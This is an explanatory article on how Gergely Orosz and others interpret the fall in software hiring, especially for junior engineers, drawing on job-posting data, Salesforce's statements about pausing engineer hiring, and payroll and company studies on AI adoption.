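# Gergely Orosz on AI and entry-level software engineering jobs

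## Who is Gergely Orosz, and how does he explain the fall in software hiring?

Gergely Orosz is a former software engineer and engineering manager who writes The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about the software industry, and hosts a podcast of the same name. He built trading software at J.P. Morgan, then worked on Skype at Microsoft and at the travel-search company Skyscanner before joining Uber in Amsterdam. He led mobile, web and backend teams there for four years and shipped part of a payments system that was processing around $65 billion a year by 2019, according to his biography on The Pragmatic Engineer. He started his blog in 2015 and the paid newsletter in 2021, according to *The Pragmatic Engineer*, a profile by the conference organiser AI Engineer. The newsletter had 1.1 million subscribers by June 2026, as Bőle reported in *Az AI-korban már Zuckerberg is pánikol* (2026), the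 page for a Hungarian podcast interview. Orosz writes mainly for engineering managers and senior engineers, so his readers include many of the people who decide whether to hire beginners.

### Where his evidence comes from

Orosz's articles on the job market combine figures from data companies with accounts from people in the industry. TrueUp supplies counts of open positions at technology companies. Workforce.ai supplies headcount, the number of people a firm employs, which it takes from professional profiles. In *State of the software engineering job market in 2025*, Orosz (2025) reports spending a month gathering data and talking with nearly 100 leaders and experienced engineers. He interviewed 30 hiring managers and three recruiters for *State of the software engineering jobs market, 2025, part 2*, and heard from more than 30 engineers and engineering leaders about their own job hunts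 for *Tech jobs market 2025, part 3*. He identifies most of the people he quotes only by job title and type of company, so readers can't verify who they are.

There is some reason to take Orosz at his word. In The Pragmatic Engineer's *Ethics Statement*, he writes that he accepts no payment for covering a company, owns no shares in publicly traded companies, and earns most of his income from subscribers. He advises two companies in return for equity and has small investments in several others (typically $5,000 to $15,000 each, none made since June 2022). He also sells podcast sponsorships, though sponsors have no say in the episodes. His listed sponsors include Linear, a software company he also uses as an example in his argument about small teams.

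The larger problem is that TrueUp's sample mostly leaves out employers such as insurers' IT departments and small-town web agencies, where plenty of people get their first programming job. It covers Big Tech (the largest technology companies, such as Google, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft), other publicly traded tech businesses, and well-known startups. These firms can pay in the top two of the three tiers into which Orosz divides engineers' salaries. His interviews also lean towards experienced people. For *Tech jobs market in 2026, part 3* he spoke with more than 50 people, and the job seekers he quotes there tend to have five, ten or more years of experience. Orosz conceded in that article that his two earlier, data-heavy instalments had failed to capture how strange the market was. His knowledge of beginners comes largely from the managers who decide whether to hire them.

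### What a junior engineer does

A junior (or entry-level) engineer is someone in their first job or first years of work who still needs regular guidance. Traditionally, a senior colleague gives the junior small, well-defined pieces of a project, such as fixing a bug that a customer reported, writing missing tests, or adding a field to a form. The junior writes the change, a more experienced engineer reads it line by line and sends it back with comments, and the junior tries again. In the first months, this can easily take more of the reviewers' time than it saves the team.

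The return comes after a couple of years, when the junior has read much of the company's code, has probably broken something customers were using, and can take on a vague problem without anyone dividing it into smaller tasks first. Some firms formalise the process. A director of engineering at a New York scaleup told Orosz about a plan to hire five or six juniors and move them through a two-year rotation until they reached mid-level.

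AI coding tools affect this arrangement because they are best at small, well-defined pieces of work. An AI coding assistant suggests or writes code while a person directs each step. An AI coding agent takes a whole task, edits the code, runs the tests and returns a finished change for review, which is roughly what a junior engineer does. A manager who compares the two only on this month's output may see little reason to hire the junior, but using an agent instead doesn't train anyone to become a senior engineer.

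Orosz traces the shortage of first jobs back to 2020, and AI is only part of his explanation. He wrote in November 2025 that companies that went remote in 2020 put off hiring juniors because they found it hard to train new people at a distance. Then the layoffs that began in 2022 made experienced engineers, who had once been difficult to get, available, and firms hired them instead.

### The February 2025 figures

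Orosz explained the wider slump in a short article in February 2025, *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* It starts with data from Indeed, a large job site that also collects adverts from other sites. Indeed publishes the number of active listings as an index, with the level just before the pandemic set to 100.

Orosz reported that US listings for software developers stood at 65% of their January 2020 level, down 8% from a year earlier. They had peaked in mid-2022 at 3.5 times that number, or about 230% of the January 2020 level. His figures are about right. FRED's *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States*, the US central bank system's public copy of the series, has the index at 66.04 on 7 February 2025, though its base is 1 February 2020, not January.

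Meanwhile, listings for all jobs were up 10% over the same five years. They were up 25% in construction, 24% in accounting and 20% in electrical engineering. They were down 7% in banking and finance, 8% in sales, 18% in hospitality and tourism and 19% in marketing, all much smaller falls than in software. No other sector had boomed as much either, and only banking came close to software's doubling. Software hiring partly followed white-collar hiring in general, but with much bigger swings.

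Software listings have since partly recovered. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the site's research arm, found that they rose almost 15% from late February 2025, while listings overall fell 7%. Software listings were still about 27.5% below the pre-pandemic level in October 2026, according to Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026).

### Why listings fell

Orosz mostly blames interest rates. When safe assets pay almost nothing, investors put more money into riskier bets such as venture capital funds, the funds back more startups, and the startups hire engineers long before they have the revenue to pay them. When safe assets pay 5%, that funding dries up. Orosz made the same case in January 2024, in *The end of 0% interest rates*. In the 2025 article he treats 2008 to 2022 as one long period of near-zero rates, and notes that the strong market for tech jobs ran from about 2010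 until rates returned to around 5% in 2023. This simplifies the history slightly, since the Federal Reserve had raised its rate to nearly 2.5% by the end of 2018 and tech companies kept hiring.

He also raises an objection to the explanation he favours. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google are highly profitable and don't need venture capital, yet they too slowed hiring and laid people off.

Over-hiring explains some of that gap. Orosz calls 2021–2022 the hottest tech jobs market of all time. Companies recruited at a record pace, then made widespread layoffs in 2023, and by 2025 many perhaps still had more engineers than they needed. Employment data fit this rather well. Indeed Hiring Lab (2025) reported that the number of Americans working in computing and mathematical occupations fell 2% in 2024 but was still 19% above its 2019 level, compared with growth of 2.4% across the economy. Firms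 had stopped advertising jobs but had kept most of the people they had hired. This explanation is hard to separate from the interest-rate one, because cheap money paid for much of the hiring.

#### The tax rule

Many American engineers suspected another cause, a change to Section 174 of the US tax code. Companies used to deduct the cost of developing software in the year they spent the money. Under the new rule, they had to spread the deduction over five years. For example, a startup that earns $1 million and spends all of it on engineers' salaries has made no profit. But it can deduct only a tenth of the salaries in the first year (the rule counts the first year as half a year), so it owes tax on $900,000, or about $189,000 at the federal rate of 21%. The rule made engineers more expensive, especially for small firms without spare cash.

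Orosz thinks the rule reduced the number of jobs in the US, but he gives two reasons why it cannot be the main cause of the fall in hiring. The first is that job listings had been dropping since 2022, while he dates the change to 2023 and expects its effects to show only from early 2024. This is the weaker reason, because the law in fact applied to tax years beginning in 2022 and the first large bills arrived in spring 2023.

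His other reason is that Section 174 binds only companies that pay US tax, yet developer listings fell in a similar way in the UK and France, and Canada's graph is nearly identical to the American one. Some listings in London or Paris come from US companies, so the rule could have reduced hiring abroad a little, but that effect would have to be implausibly large to produce the same curve in several countries at once. Most of the fall must have causes common to all of them, and rising interest rates and a pandemic hiring boom are both candidates.

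Australia doesn't fit easily with the interest-rate explanation. Its central bank also raised rates steeply from 2022, yet it was the only country in Orosz's comparison where developer listings were no lower than in 2020. He calls the Australian figures eye-catching but doesn't explain them.

#### Smaller teams

Orosz next wonders whether companies have found that they need fewer engineers. Linear had 25 engineers and more than 10,000 companies as customers. The social network Bluesky had passed 30 million users with 13 engineers, and its web, iPhone and Android apps shared one codebase that a single developer originally built. He attributes this partly to programming languages such as TypeScript, which let one person work on both the visible part of a product and the servers behind it, and to AI tools, which make it easier still to move between technologies. Two admired startups can't account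 for a national drop in listings, but other founders might copy them.

#### AI

Orosz's position on AI has two parts, and quoting only one misrepresents him. He first gives reasons to expect a large effect. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind AI coding tools, are unusually well suited to programming because programming languages are simpler than human ones, there is a vast amount of good public code to train on, and developers can catch many of a model's mistakes immediately by running automated tests. About 75% of the engineers in his 2024 survey already used some AI tool for coding.

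Orosz doubts that companies are hiring less because they expect these tools to make their existing engineers more productive. "I don't really buy this logic", he writes. But he can believe that several companies slowed or paused hiring to "wait and see" while they gathered more data. He also allows that some managers no longer regard engineering as the bottleneck, and mentions Salesforce, which had said it would keep its engineering headcount flat. By the end of the article he is firmer: "I'm sure that LLMs contribute somewhat to the stalling in developer hiring". He attributes this to uncertainty at large companies amid the hype about productivity.

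So he doubts that firms had already made gains from AI and cut their hiring plans to match, but he is confident that some had put off decisions about hiring. The difference matters to job seekers because a company that is waiting may start hiring again once it decides. But both cases look the same in a count of job adverts, and Orosz does not quantify "somewhat".

The timing of the decline supports his view that AI played a minor part. Indeed Hiring Lab found that nearly half of the net decline in tech listings between the peak and July 2025 came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The steep fall continued through early 2023, when few firms had done much with such tools. From late 2023, tech listings moved roughly in step with listings for jobs that AI hardly affects, such as nursing and food service. If AI had been steadily reducing demand for developers, the two should have diverged.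 Local economies also mattered. Tech listings fell 28% in Austin, where other listings rose 11%, and 51% in Boston, where other listings fell 8%.

AI could still be holding back a recovery in hiring. Laura Ullrich, Indeed's director of economic research, told CIO Dive that AI hadn't caused the bust but might be slowing the rebound. Orosz had written something similar. After interviewing hiring managers in October 2025, he still said he had not found AI to be the main cause of the odd state of the market.

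### His doubts about the data

Orosz doubted the Indeed data he was using. Indeed listed 663 jobs at Microsoft, while Microsoft's own site listed more than 1,000 containing the word "software". He also struggled to find on Indeed several jobs advertised on the job board of Y Combinator, the startup investor. He thought employers might be posting on Indeed less, or blocking it from copying their adverts. He concluded that the data probably showed the direction of hiring correctly, but were not representative of startups and probably not very reliable for Big Tech.

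He had reason to worry. In *State of the tech job market*, Rachitsky (2026) used TrueUp's worldwide counts and found that open engineering roles at tech companies grew 29% through 2024, while Indeed's US index fell 8% over nearly the same twelve months. The two sources presumably disagree because they cover different employers.

Job adverts are also an imprecise measure of hiring. Rachitsky's other source, Live Data Technologies, tracks people as they change employers. By its count, US companies hired about 113,000 software engineers in the year to April 2026, down from 239,000 at the 2022 peak, and the number fell every year in between. These figures support Orosz's central claim that hiring collapsed, even if Indeed's index shows only roughly where it did.

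### Two futures for the industry

The article ends with two scenarios for what might come next. In the optimistic one, LLMs make small teams much more productive and software cheaper to build, so people build more of it. Founders start more companies, and traditional businesses that used to buy their software set up their own teams. In the pessimistic one, companies produce the same software with fewer people, and the industry stagnates or shrinks. Orosz says he cannot see the pessimistic scenario happening because so many parts of the world still lack good software. He argues that entrepreneurs would have to ignore the chance to build their ideas for far less money.

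Future hiring depends largely on how much more software people will want once its price falls, and Orosz admits he doesn't know one large part of the answer. People who can't program were starting to make working apps by describing them in English, using services such as Replit, Lovable and Bolt.new. If ten or a hundred times as many people do this, some of their projects will earn money, and the owners will need professionals to repair and extend the code. Regardless, he expected Big Tech to hire more slowly than before, and he saw no sign that startups were hiring faster.

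Even the optimistic scenario has no clear place for junior engineers. More teams of three or four very productive people would mean more jobs for engineers, but such small teams have little time to review a beginner's work, and taking over a stranger's half-working, AI-written app is a hard first assignment.

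## What did Orosz make of Salesforce's claim that AI let it stop hiring engineers?

In February 2025 Orosz used Salesforce as an example of a company that might no longer see engineering as the bottleneck. Salesforce sells software that businesses use to keep track of their customers. Since autumn 2024 it has also sold Agentforce, AI agents that answer customers' questions and follow up sales leads. Marc Benioff, its founder and chief executive, has argued since December 2024 that AI lets the company manage without more engineers, though some versions of his claim leave far more room for new hires than others.

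### Benioff's statements, 2024–2026

Benioff told 20VC, a venture capital podcast, "We're not adding any more software engineers next year" in an episode dated 9 December, *Marc Benioff, Salesforce Founder* (2024). His reason, as quoted by Martin (2024) in *Salesforce Will Hire No More Software Engineers in 2025, Says Marc Benioff*, was that Agentforce and other AI tools had made the engineering teams more than 30% more productive that year. He also expected to have fewer support engineers and to add 1,000 to 2,000 salespeople. He sounded less certain in a January 2025 podcast interview, where he said Salesforce was "seriously debating" whether to hire any engineers that year, according to IT Pro's *‘Maybe we aren't going to hire anybody this year’*.

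Marc Benioff, Salesforce's CEO, dropped his earlier "maybe" on an earnings call that Salesforce (2025) had scheduled for 26 February. "We're not going to hire any new engineers this year", he said, according to TechRadar's *Salesforce CEO says no plans to hire more engineers*, and he repeated the 30% figure. CRN's *Salesforce Q4 2025 Earnings* reported that the company had about 76,000 employees at the time and planned to shift 9,000 support staff towards sales and marketing.

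By July 2025 the claim had softened a little. Benioff wrote in the Financial Times that engineering hiring was largely on pause (Ma, 2025, *Marc Benioff says AI is radically reshaping Salesforce*). AI had generated a quarter of the company's net new code for research and development in the first quarter. The same month, Fortune (2025) reported that Salesforce would not be adding customer service agents or lawyers either.

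The first of these statements to give a number of engineers came in January 2026, when Benioff said on the technology talk show TBPN, "I've held my engineering headcount mostly flat this year", and put the number at about 15,000. IT Pro's *‘They’re more productive than ever’* treats this as evidence that Salesforce carried out its 2025 hiring freeze, but a company can keep its headcount flat and still hire replacements for everyone who leaves. Benioff had meanwhile hired 20% more account executives, the salespeople who manage particular customers.

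In April 2026 he made two statements that seem inconsistent with his earlier ones. According to IT Pro's *Marc Benioff thinks AI isn't quite ready to replace software engineers*, he told another podcast that the models "still cannot operate autonomously" and that the leading AI companies were still advertising many engineering jobs. Later that month he posted on X that Salesforce was hiring "1,000 new grads & interns right now" to work on its AI products. Angelo (2026), in *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says AI won’t kill entry-level jobs*, noted that this followed job cuts in February, which removed fewer than 1,000 roles, some of them connected with Agentforce.

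On the earnings call a month later, on 27 May, he returned to his original message, saying that the company had employed about 15,000 engineers for about two years and that "we're not hiring more engineers" (official transcript, Salesforce, 2026). Total staff had reached 83,000, with most of the growth in sales. On the August call, he mentioned 15,000 account executives, so the company now had about as many of them as engineers (second transcript, Salesforce, 2026). In September, *‘We remain true to our mission’* (Kelly, 2026) reported plans to increase hiring in the UK, without singling out engineers.

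### Orosz's reading

In *The Pulse #120*, published on 16 January 2025, Orosz asked what Salesforce's hiring freeze meant. Only paying subscribers can read that issue, so this account relies on his summary of its argument in a free article the following month on job openings. There he describes a flat headcount rather than an end to hiring, and Benioff's later figures support that description.

Orosz first points out that Salesforce has a motive to make this claim. It sells AI agents, so it gains when customers believe that agents make a workforce more productive, and it can use its own engineering department to advertise them. Benioff's later remarks strengthen this point. In December 2024 he credited the gains partly to Agentforce, a product Salesforce had unveiled less than three months before and promoted mainly for customer service. But in April 2026 he said his engineers use Anthropic's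 models, OpenAI's Codex and the code editor Cursor, which are all other companies' products. Even if the productivity gain is real, it may be little evidence of how well the agents Salesforce sells work.

Yet Orosz takes Salesforce's ability to afford 1,000 additional salespeople as a sign that the reported gain has some substance, because the company "might be building software faster than it can sell it". If engineers finish products faster than the sales force can sell them, extra money is better spent on sales.

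This inference is weaker than it looks, because a company with a new kind of product needs people to explain it however fast its engineers work, and Benioff gave this reason for the sales hiring. Better support for Orosz came fifteen months later, on the May 2026 call, when Benioff said that the rate of innovation "far exceeds the ability for customer adoption". He was boasting about the technology, but he was also describing the imbalance Orosz had guessed at.

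Playing devil's advocate, Orosz also suggests that Salesforce may have been building the wrong products if it needed so many more people to sell them, given its strong distribution network and many partners. Some evidence at the time supported this. Martin mentions a reviewer who got mixed results from Agentforce in December 2024, and CRN reported that Salesforce had closed 5,000 Agentforce deals by February 2025, of which just over 3,000 were paid.

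Later sales figures count against it, at least for Agentforce. The product's annual recurring revenue passed $1 billion in the spring of 2026 and reached $1.5 billion by August, so customers evidently want it. But that was only about 3% of the roughly $46 billion in revenue Salesforce expected for the year, and in May the company reported weak demand for its marketing, commerce and data-analysis products. It is harder to know whether engineers should have been working on something else, since slow adoption would look much the same either way.

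### Hiring pauses before the AI agents

Salesforce was holding back on hiring well before it had AI agents. It froze hiring from October 2022 to January 2023, then laid off about 7,000 people, roughly a tenth of its staff. Benioff told employees that "we hired too many people" during the pandemic, and Orosz describes the same over-hiring across the industry.

In a memo leaked in January 2024, Ross Harmes, chief of staff to Slack's chief technology officer, told colleagues that Salesforce was pausing all hiring in its technology and product divisions (Robison, 2024, *Salesforce and Slack ‘pause all hiring’ in tech and product divisions*). Harmes expected the pause to last at least a quarter, with its end depending on "how the numbers are looking". Managers would keep their open positions but fill them later. Salesforce did not dispute that the memo was genuine, but it disputed the contents,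 saying it was continuing "strategic hiring" and had not frozen hiring in any department.

Without the denial, the memo would nearly settle the question. But even if Harmes overstated the pause, someone senior in the engineering organisation believed in early 2024 that hiring was to stop for financial reasons, and the passages Robison quotes from the memo don't mention AI productivity. Benioff's own timeline also casts doubt on the AI explanation. If the number of engineers had been flat for about two years in May 2026, it levelled off around the spring of 2024, some months before Salesforce unveiled Agentforce. AI coding assistants were already common by then and may have helped, but the coding agents that Benioff credited in May 2026 with "even more dramatic capability" were, by his account, new that year.

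### What a flat headcount means

The figures in this worked example are illustrative because they take Benioff's two round numbers as exact and add an assumption about how many people leave.

With a 30% gain in productivity, about 11,500 of Salesforce's 15,000 engineers could have produced its old output (15,000 ÷ 1.3), and the company could have let some 3,500 go. It kept them, so if the 30% figure is right, it found a use for nearly a third more software. That is closer to the optimistic scenario in Orosz's February article than to the pessimistic one.

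AI might have removed 4,500 engineering jobs, the number Salesforce would have had to add to get the same output without it. But Salesforce might not have hired those engineers anyway. A company trying to raise its profit margin might have stayed at 15,000 engineers and built less software, in which case AI increased its output without eliminating any jobs.

If 10% of the engineers leave each year, keeping the headcount flat takes 1,500 replacements annually. If Salesforce had hired no one, it would have had 13,500 engineers after one year and 12,150 after two. Benioff still counted about 15,000, so unless hardly anyone left, the company must have replaced those who did. Some replacements may have come from other departments or from companies Salesforce bought, such as the data-management firm Informatica. The rest must have been ordinary hires, made while newspapers were reporting a hiring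 freeze.

### AI or cost control

Benioff himself has linked the two explanations. On the May 2026 call he called not hiring engineers "a key part of our margin story". The company's operating margin, by its preferred measure, had just risen by 2.5 percentage points to 34.8%. Saha (2026), in *Salesforce postQ*, credits the strong profits to both disciplined cost control and early gains from AI. Morgan, in *Marc Benioff Explains Hiring Changes as AI Slows Engineering Growth*, notes that Benioff's statements about needing fewer engineers have often coincided with restructuring and efforts to widen margins. Salesforce's share price had also fallen by more than 31% in the year to April 2026, so he had good reason to give investors an encouraging explanation for a hiring decision.

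The productivity figures don't settle whether AI let Salesforce stop hiring engineers. Martin points out in *AI Can’t Replace Software Engineers Yet, Marc Benioff Says* that the 30% Benioff quoted in April 2026 was the figure he had used in late 2024, although the tools had improved a great deal in between. Benioff also said in April that he wouldn't call his engineers 100% more productive. A month later Robin Washington, the chief operating and financial officer, said that AI coding tools had let Salesforce double the features and code it shipped in a year, with fewer incidents and defects. With a flat headcount, that is 100% more per engineer. The two statements are compatible only if shipped code is a poor measure of productivity, which it probably is, since AI tools make it easy to produce a lot of code. Benioff can also be imprecise with numbers. In January 2026 he suggested that 10,000,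 20,000 or 30,000 companies were deploying Agentforce, while IT Pro found just over 12,000 in the company's official figures.

Some evidence does suggest that AI had an effect. Salesforce cut customer support, where its AI agents now handle a large share of enquiries, from 9,000 people to 5,000. It also hired 20% more account executives, which a company that only wanted to save money would be unlikely to do. The effect on engineering is less clear, because general and administrative headcount was flat too.

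Salesforce's own records could show whether AI or budget limits slowed its engineering hiring. The most useful records would be each team's engineering hires and departures since 2022, alongside the date it started using AI tools. If hiring slowed first in the teams that adopted the tools first, AI was probably responsible, but if it slowed everywhere in the same quarter, the cause was more likely a budget. It would also help to know whether the company set its headcount target before or after it measured the productivity gain, and whether jobs moved to countries with lower salaries. Based on public information, Salesforce probably began to limit engineering headcount for financial reasons, and AI then made it easier to continue.

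### Whether juniors lost out

Neither Benioff's statements nor Orosz's summary distinguishes beginners from other engineers, so the 15,000 could include as many beginners as in 2022 or hardly any.

Beginners may have done worse, though the evidence is indirect. Ma reported that 51% of Salesforce's hires in the first quarter of 2025 already worked there. That figure covers the whole company, but a firm that fills vacancies with its own staff has fewer openings for outsiders, including new graduates. A manager allowed only one replacement for a departing senior engineer also has reason to ask for another senior.

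The 1,000 graduates and interns of April 2026 suggest the opposite, but less strongly than the headlines implied. Benioff did not say how many were interns, who may leave after a summer, or how many of the graduates would write software. He gave no figure for earlier years, so the 1,000 might be an increase or the usual intake. A spokesperson told Angelo that the company had nothing to add. The recruitment doesn't contradict what Benioff said about engineers in May. In the illustrative example above, 500 graduate engineers would fill a third of the year's 1,500 vacancies and leave the headcount unchanged.

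## Are AI tools shrinking entry-level software jobs?

Benioff's figures don't separate out beginners, but Orosz has looked for evidence across the industry, and what he reported changed considerably within ten months. In September 2025, he noted in *The Pulse #145* that fewer young developers seemed to be getting hired in the US (Orosz, 2025). Yet he summed up his data from the same month as showing a slow, steady rise in recruitment at Big Tech companies and startups. If both observations were right, beginners were missing out on a recovery, and a general shortage of jobs couldn't fully explain why.

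### Signs of a rebound in November 2025

Two months later he thought junior hiring might be coming back, though he put a question mark in the heading. He attributed the slump to remote work and the surplus of senior engineers after the 2022 layoffs, neither of which involves AI. If he is right about the causes, junior hiring should recover more or less by itself as people return to offices and laid-off engineers find work.

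Engineering leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic, whom Orosz met at their San Francisco headquarters, confirmed that they were hiring junior software engineers for the first time. Netflix had hired only senior engineers for 25 years, but its chief technology officer, Elizabeth Stone, told him it had started taking new graduates. Orosz also reported that Shopify was hiring 1,000 interns a year, GitHub was hiring more than before, and Cloudflare planned to take 1,111 in 2026 (a reference to 1.1.1.1, the address of one of its internet services).

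A manager in Boston told Orosz that he was filling most open roles with very junior people, partly because they were keen on AI tools. But AI had stopped junior hiring at one company at least. A manager at this publicly traded company in San Francisco said that it had hired no juniors for two years while it "pushed AI to its limit". Engineers there could submit changes of 10,000 lines that colleagues barely reviewed, which left the foundations of the product unmaintainable, and the company was now backing away from the policy.

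These examples are weaker evidence of a general rebound than they look. Shopify's hires were interns, and it had so far made full-time offers to about one in five of them. Netflix was starting from roughly zero, so any graduate hiring counts as growth. An Amazon manager in Seattle reported a large influx of entry-level engineers whose friends had mostly got into Meta, Google or similar companies, but new Amazon hires from good universities aren't representative of graduates.

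Orosz also printed a dissenting view from Amit Matani, who runs the jobs site Wellfound. The site has 12 million active candidates, about half of them software engineers, and more than 27,000 companies recruiting. Matani said juniors were having a harder time, with fewer jobs and many more computer science graduates competing for them. Wellfound leans towards startups, but Matani could see far more of the market than any one hiring manager.

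### The June 2026 figures

The next set of data supported Matani. Orosz (2026) reported in *State of the software engineering job market in 2026, part 2* that new graduates made up one in ten engineering hires at larger US tech companies in 2025, down from nearly three in ten in 2023. New graduates here are people who got a software engineering job less than a year after graduating. Live Data Technologies compared intern and engineer hiring at 30 to 80 large public tech companies and found that intern hiring had fallen since 2022.

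Graduates of "elite" universities (the 20 best US colleges for computer science) were taking a growing share of the remaining graduate jobs, but finding a job still wasn't easy for them. If a company cuts its graduate intake from 100 to 40 and the elite share rises from 30% to 50%, it hires 20 elite graduates instead of 30.

Meanwhile, software engineering openings had risen 7% at top companies over the previous year, and openings for AI engineers, who build products on top of AI models, had risen 60%. Neither figure separates entry-level jobs from the rest. The AI engineering boom probably helped beginners least, because employers wanted people who had already built such products. An engineer with about two years' experience working on applications based on language models told Orosz in July 2026 that it was the greatest job market they had ever seen.

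### A falling share and a falling count

New graduates' share of hires can fall from three in ten to one in ten without any loss of graduate jobs, if companies hire many more experienced engineers. Suppose a company hired 1,000 engineers in 2023, including 290 new graduates. If it hired 1,000 again in 2025 and one in ten was a graduate, it hired 100 graduates, about two-thirds fewer than in 2023. If it hired 2,900 engineers in 2025, one in ten would be 290 graduates, the same number as in 2023.

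Large US tech companies almost certainly did not triple their hiring. Live Data Technologies' national count of software engineers hired, which Rachitsky used, fell every year from 2022. So the number of graduates these companies hired must have fallen too, though perhaps by less than the change in share suggests. Starting from 2023 may also exaggerate the drop. Companies were laying people off that year and wanted few experienced hires, but many had promised jobs to graduates months earlier, which would have made the graduate share unusually high.

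SignalFire (2026), a venture capital firm that tracks the careers of more than 650 million people, compared the number of hires at 12 large tech companies with 2019. Total hiring was down 25% and engineering hiring only 11%, but hiring of new graduates and other entry-level staff was down roughly 65%. Because total hiring also fell, the entry-level share of all hires fell by less, a little over half.

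The 65% figure seems to cover beginners in every department. Hiring fell 48% for designers and 36% for marketers, so junior engineers may have done somewhat better than beginners as a whole. SignalFire's startup figures look less reliable. It put entry-level hiring at early-stage startups about 76% below 2019, but a year earlier SignalFire (2025) had put the fall in graduate hires at startups at just over 30%. If both figures measured the same thing, startups would have had to cut graduate hiring very sharply within a year, so a change in method or in the companies covered is a more likely explanation for the gap.

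SignalFire's report may not be independent confirmation of Orosz's data. Orosz used SignalFire's figures on staff retention in the same June article, and the graduate figures may come from the same source. Even if they don't, companies that track careers tend to rely on the same online profiles. SignalFire also invests in startups, and its report encourages graduates to found companies, so it has some interest in making ordinary employment look bleak.

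The managers who spoke to Orosz in November may still have been right. Many were describing plans, and a decision in autumn 2025 to hire more graduates the following summer would not show up in the 2025 figures. The companies he named were also a small part of the market. Netflix could hire 50 graduates without noticeably changing the average for large tech companies. But the June figures do undermine the idea that these companies were typical.

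### Payroll records

Payroll records are a better source than online profiles. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the US. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI can do, with software engineering and customer service near the top, and tracked employment in each by age. By September 2025, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen 16% relative to young people in less exposed ones, while experienced workers' employment was stable.

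The 16% estimate controls for shocks to individual firms. If a company cuts its budget because interest rates have risen, it will probably hire fewer young programmers and fewer young people in other jobs. Comparing the two groups within the same company removes most of that effect, leaving a decline specific to the exposed occupations.

In its August 2026 revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026) extends the data to June 2026 and puts the gap at 19%. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 16%, because it comes from a simpler, descriptive comparison. On the newer measure, the gap was about 15% in July 2025, according to 冷眸's *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. It therefore widened by about four percentage points in eleven months, during the period in which Orosz had hoped for a rebound.

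The 19% gap is relative to employment in less exposed occupations, so it doesn't mean that 19% of young programmers lost their jobs. If employment in those occupations grew from 100 to 110, the exposed group would go from 100 to about 89, a loss. If it grew from 100 to 130, the exposed group would reach about 105, a gain. For software developers alone, there is evidence of an actual fall. *A proposal: how to hire junior engineers in the age of AI*, a November 2026 post on Seldo.com, cites the Stanford research for a drop of nearly 20% in employment of developers aged 22 to 25 since the peak in late 2022.

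Several of the results don't fit easily with Orosz's explanation of the slump. The gap persists when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computer occupations, so a surplus of laid-off software engineers can't account for all of it. It also persists when they control for remote work and for exposure to rising interest rates, the cause Orosz had favoured in February 2025. Most of the gap comes from companies hiring fewer young people, and little comes from extra departures, as one would expect if managers were giving beginners' tasks to AI.

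The authors still decline to call this a causal effect, with good reason. The gap shrinks once they control for education, some of the trends began before generative AI, and the pattern is stronger in ADP's data than in national surveys. The revised results also depend more on the choice of model once the authors allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring, which matters because the firm-level comparison was among the best reasons for blaming AI.

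### Companies that adopt AI

A more direct test is to track what happens inside companies once they start using AI. Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, did this with 1.25 billion job adverts and 154 million employment records from 41 countries. They identified adopters by their adverts for jobs involving generative AI, then compared the adopters' foreign branches with similar branches of other companies. They presumably chose foreign branches because head office made the decision to adopt AI, so local economic conditions are less likely to have caused both the adoption and the change in hiring.

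The junior share of the workforce fell at the adopters' branches mainly because they took on more senior people, and less because the number of juniors fell. This is a milder version of what happened at the 2,900-hire company in the example above. Most of the juniors such a company would otherwise have employed may still be there, even if it appears from outside to be turning against beginners. But the study covers all kinds of work, and some evidence suggests that juniors moved away from the occupations AI affects most, so young programmers could have lost out even where juniors in general did not.

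Anthropic, one of Orosz's examples of the rebound, is an extreme case of AI adoption. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, October 2026) reported that juniors had made up a smaller share of the company's technical hires as its use of AI agents grew. According to passages quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), juniors fell from 27% of technical hires in early 2025 to 9%, and from 21% to 14% of existing technical staff. Job adverts for juniors fell especially sharply from December 2025, the month after Orosz published his article.

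The 27% is hard to reconcile with what Orosz heard. If more than a quarter of Anthropic's technical hires in early 2025 were junior, the company can hardly have started hiring them that autumn. Perhaps its leaders meant a formal programme for new graduates, or Anthropic's lowest grades include people with several years of experience, but in either case "for the first time ever" was too strong.

Anthropic also tripled in size in a year. If its technical hiring tripled as well, the share of juniors could fall from 27 in every 100 hires to 27 in every 300 without any change in the number hired. But in an internal survey in April 2026, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because they used AI, according to Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026). Co-founder Jack Clark gave a reason in an interview quoted in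 The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*: "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". Claude can run experiments that once needed a large team, so Anthropic wants people who know which ones are worth running.

Like Salesforce, Anthropic sells the product it credits. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) relates that researchers who spoke to the Guardian questioned the motives and framing of Anthropic's report. The company was then close to listing on the stock market. Still, the managers' answers are some of the most direct evidence available that AI changed anyone's hiring plans. Anthropic uses AI far more heavily than most companies, yet four in five software managers there did not report cutting back.

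### Evidence of little effect

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found that unemployment among recent graduates did not spike in summer 2026 compared with earlier summers. It also did not rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young workers without a degree. They used the US government's monthly household survey for June, July and August, reasoning that this might be the first summer in which enough workplaces used AI for an effect to show.

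Discouraged graduates who stop looking for work drop out of the official unemployment rate, so Fairlie and Wu also counted people who weren't searching but said they wanted a job. This raised the graduates' rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

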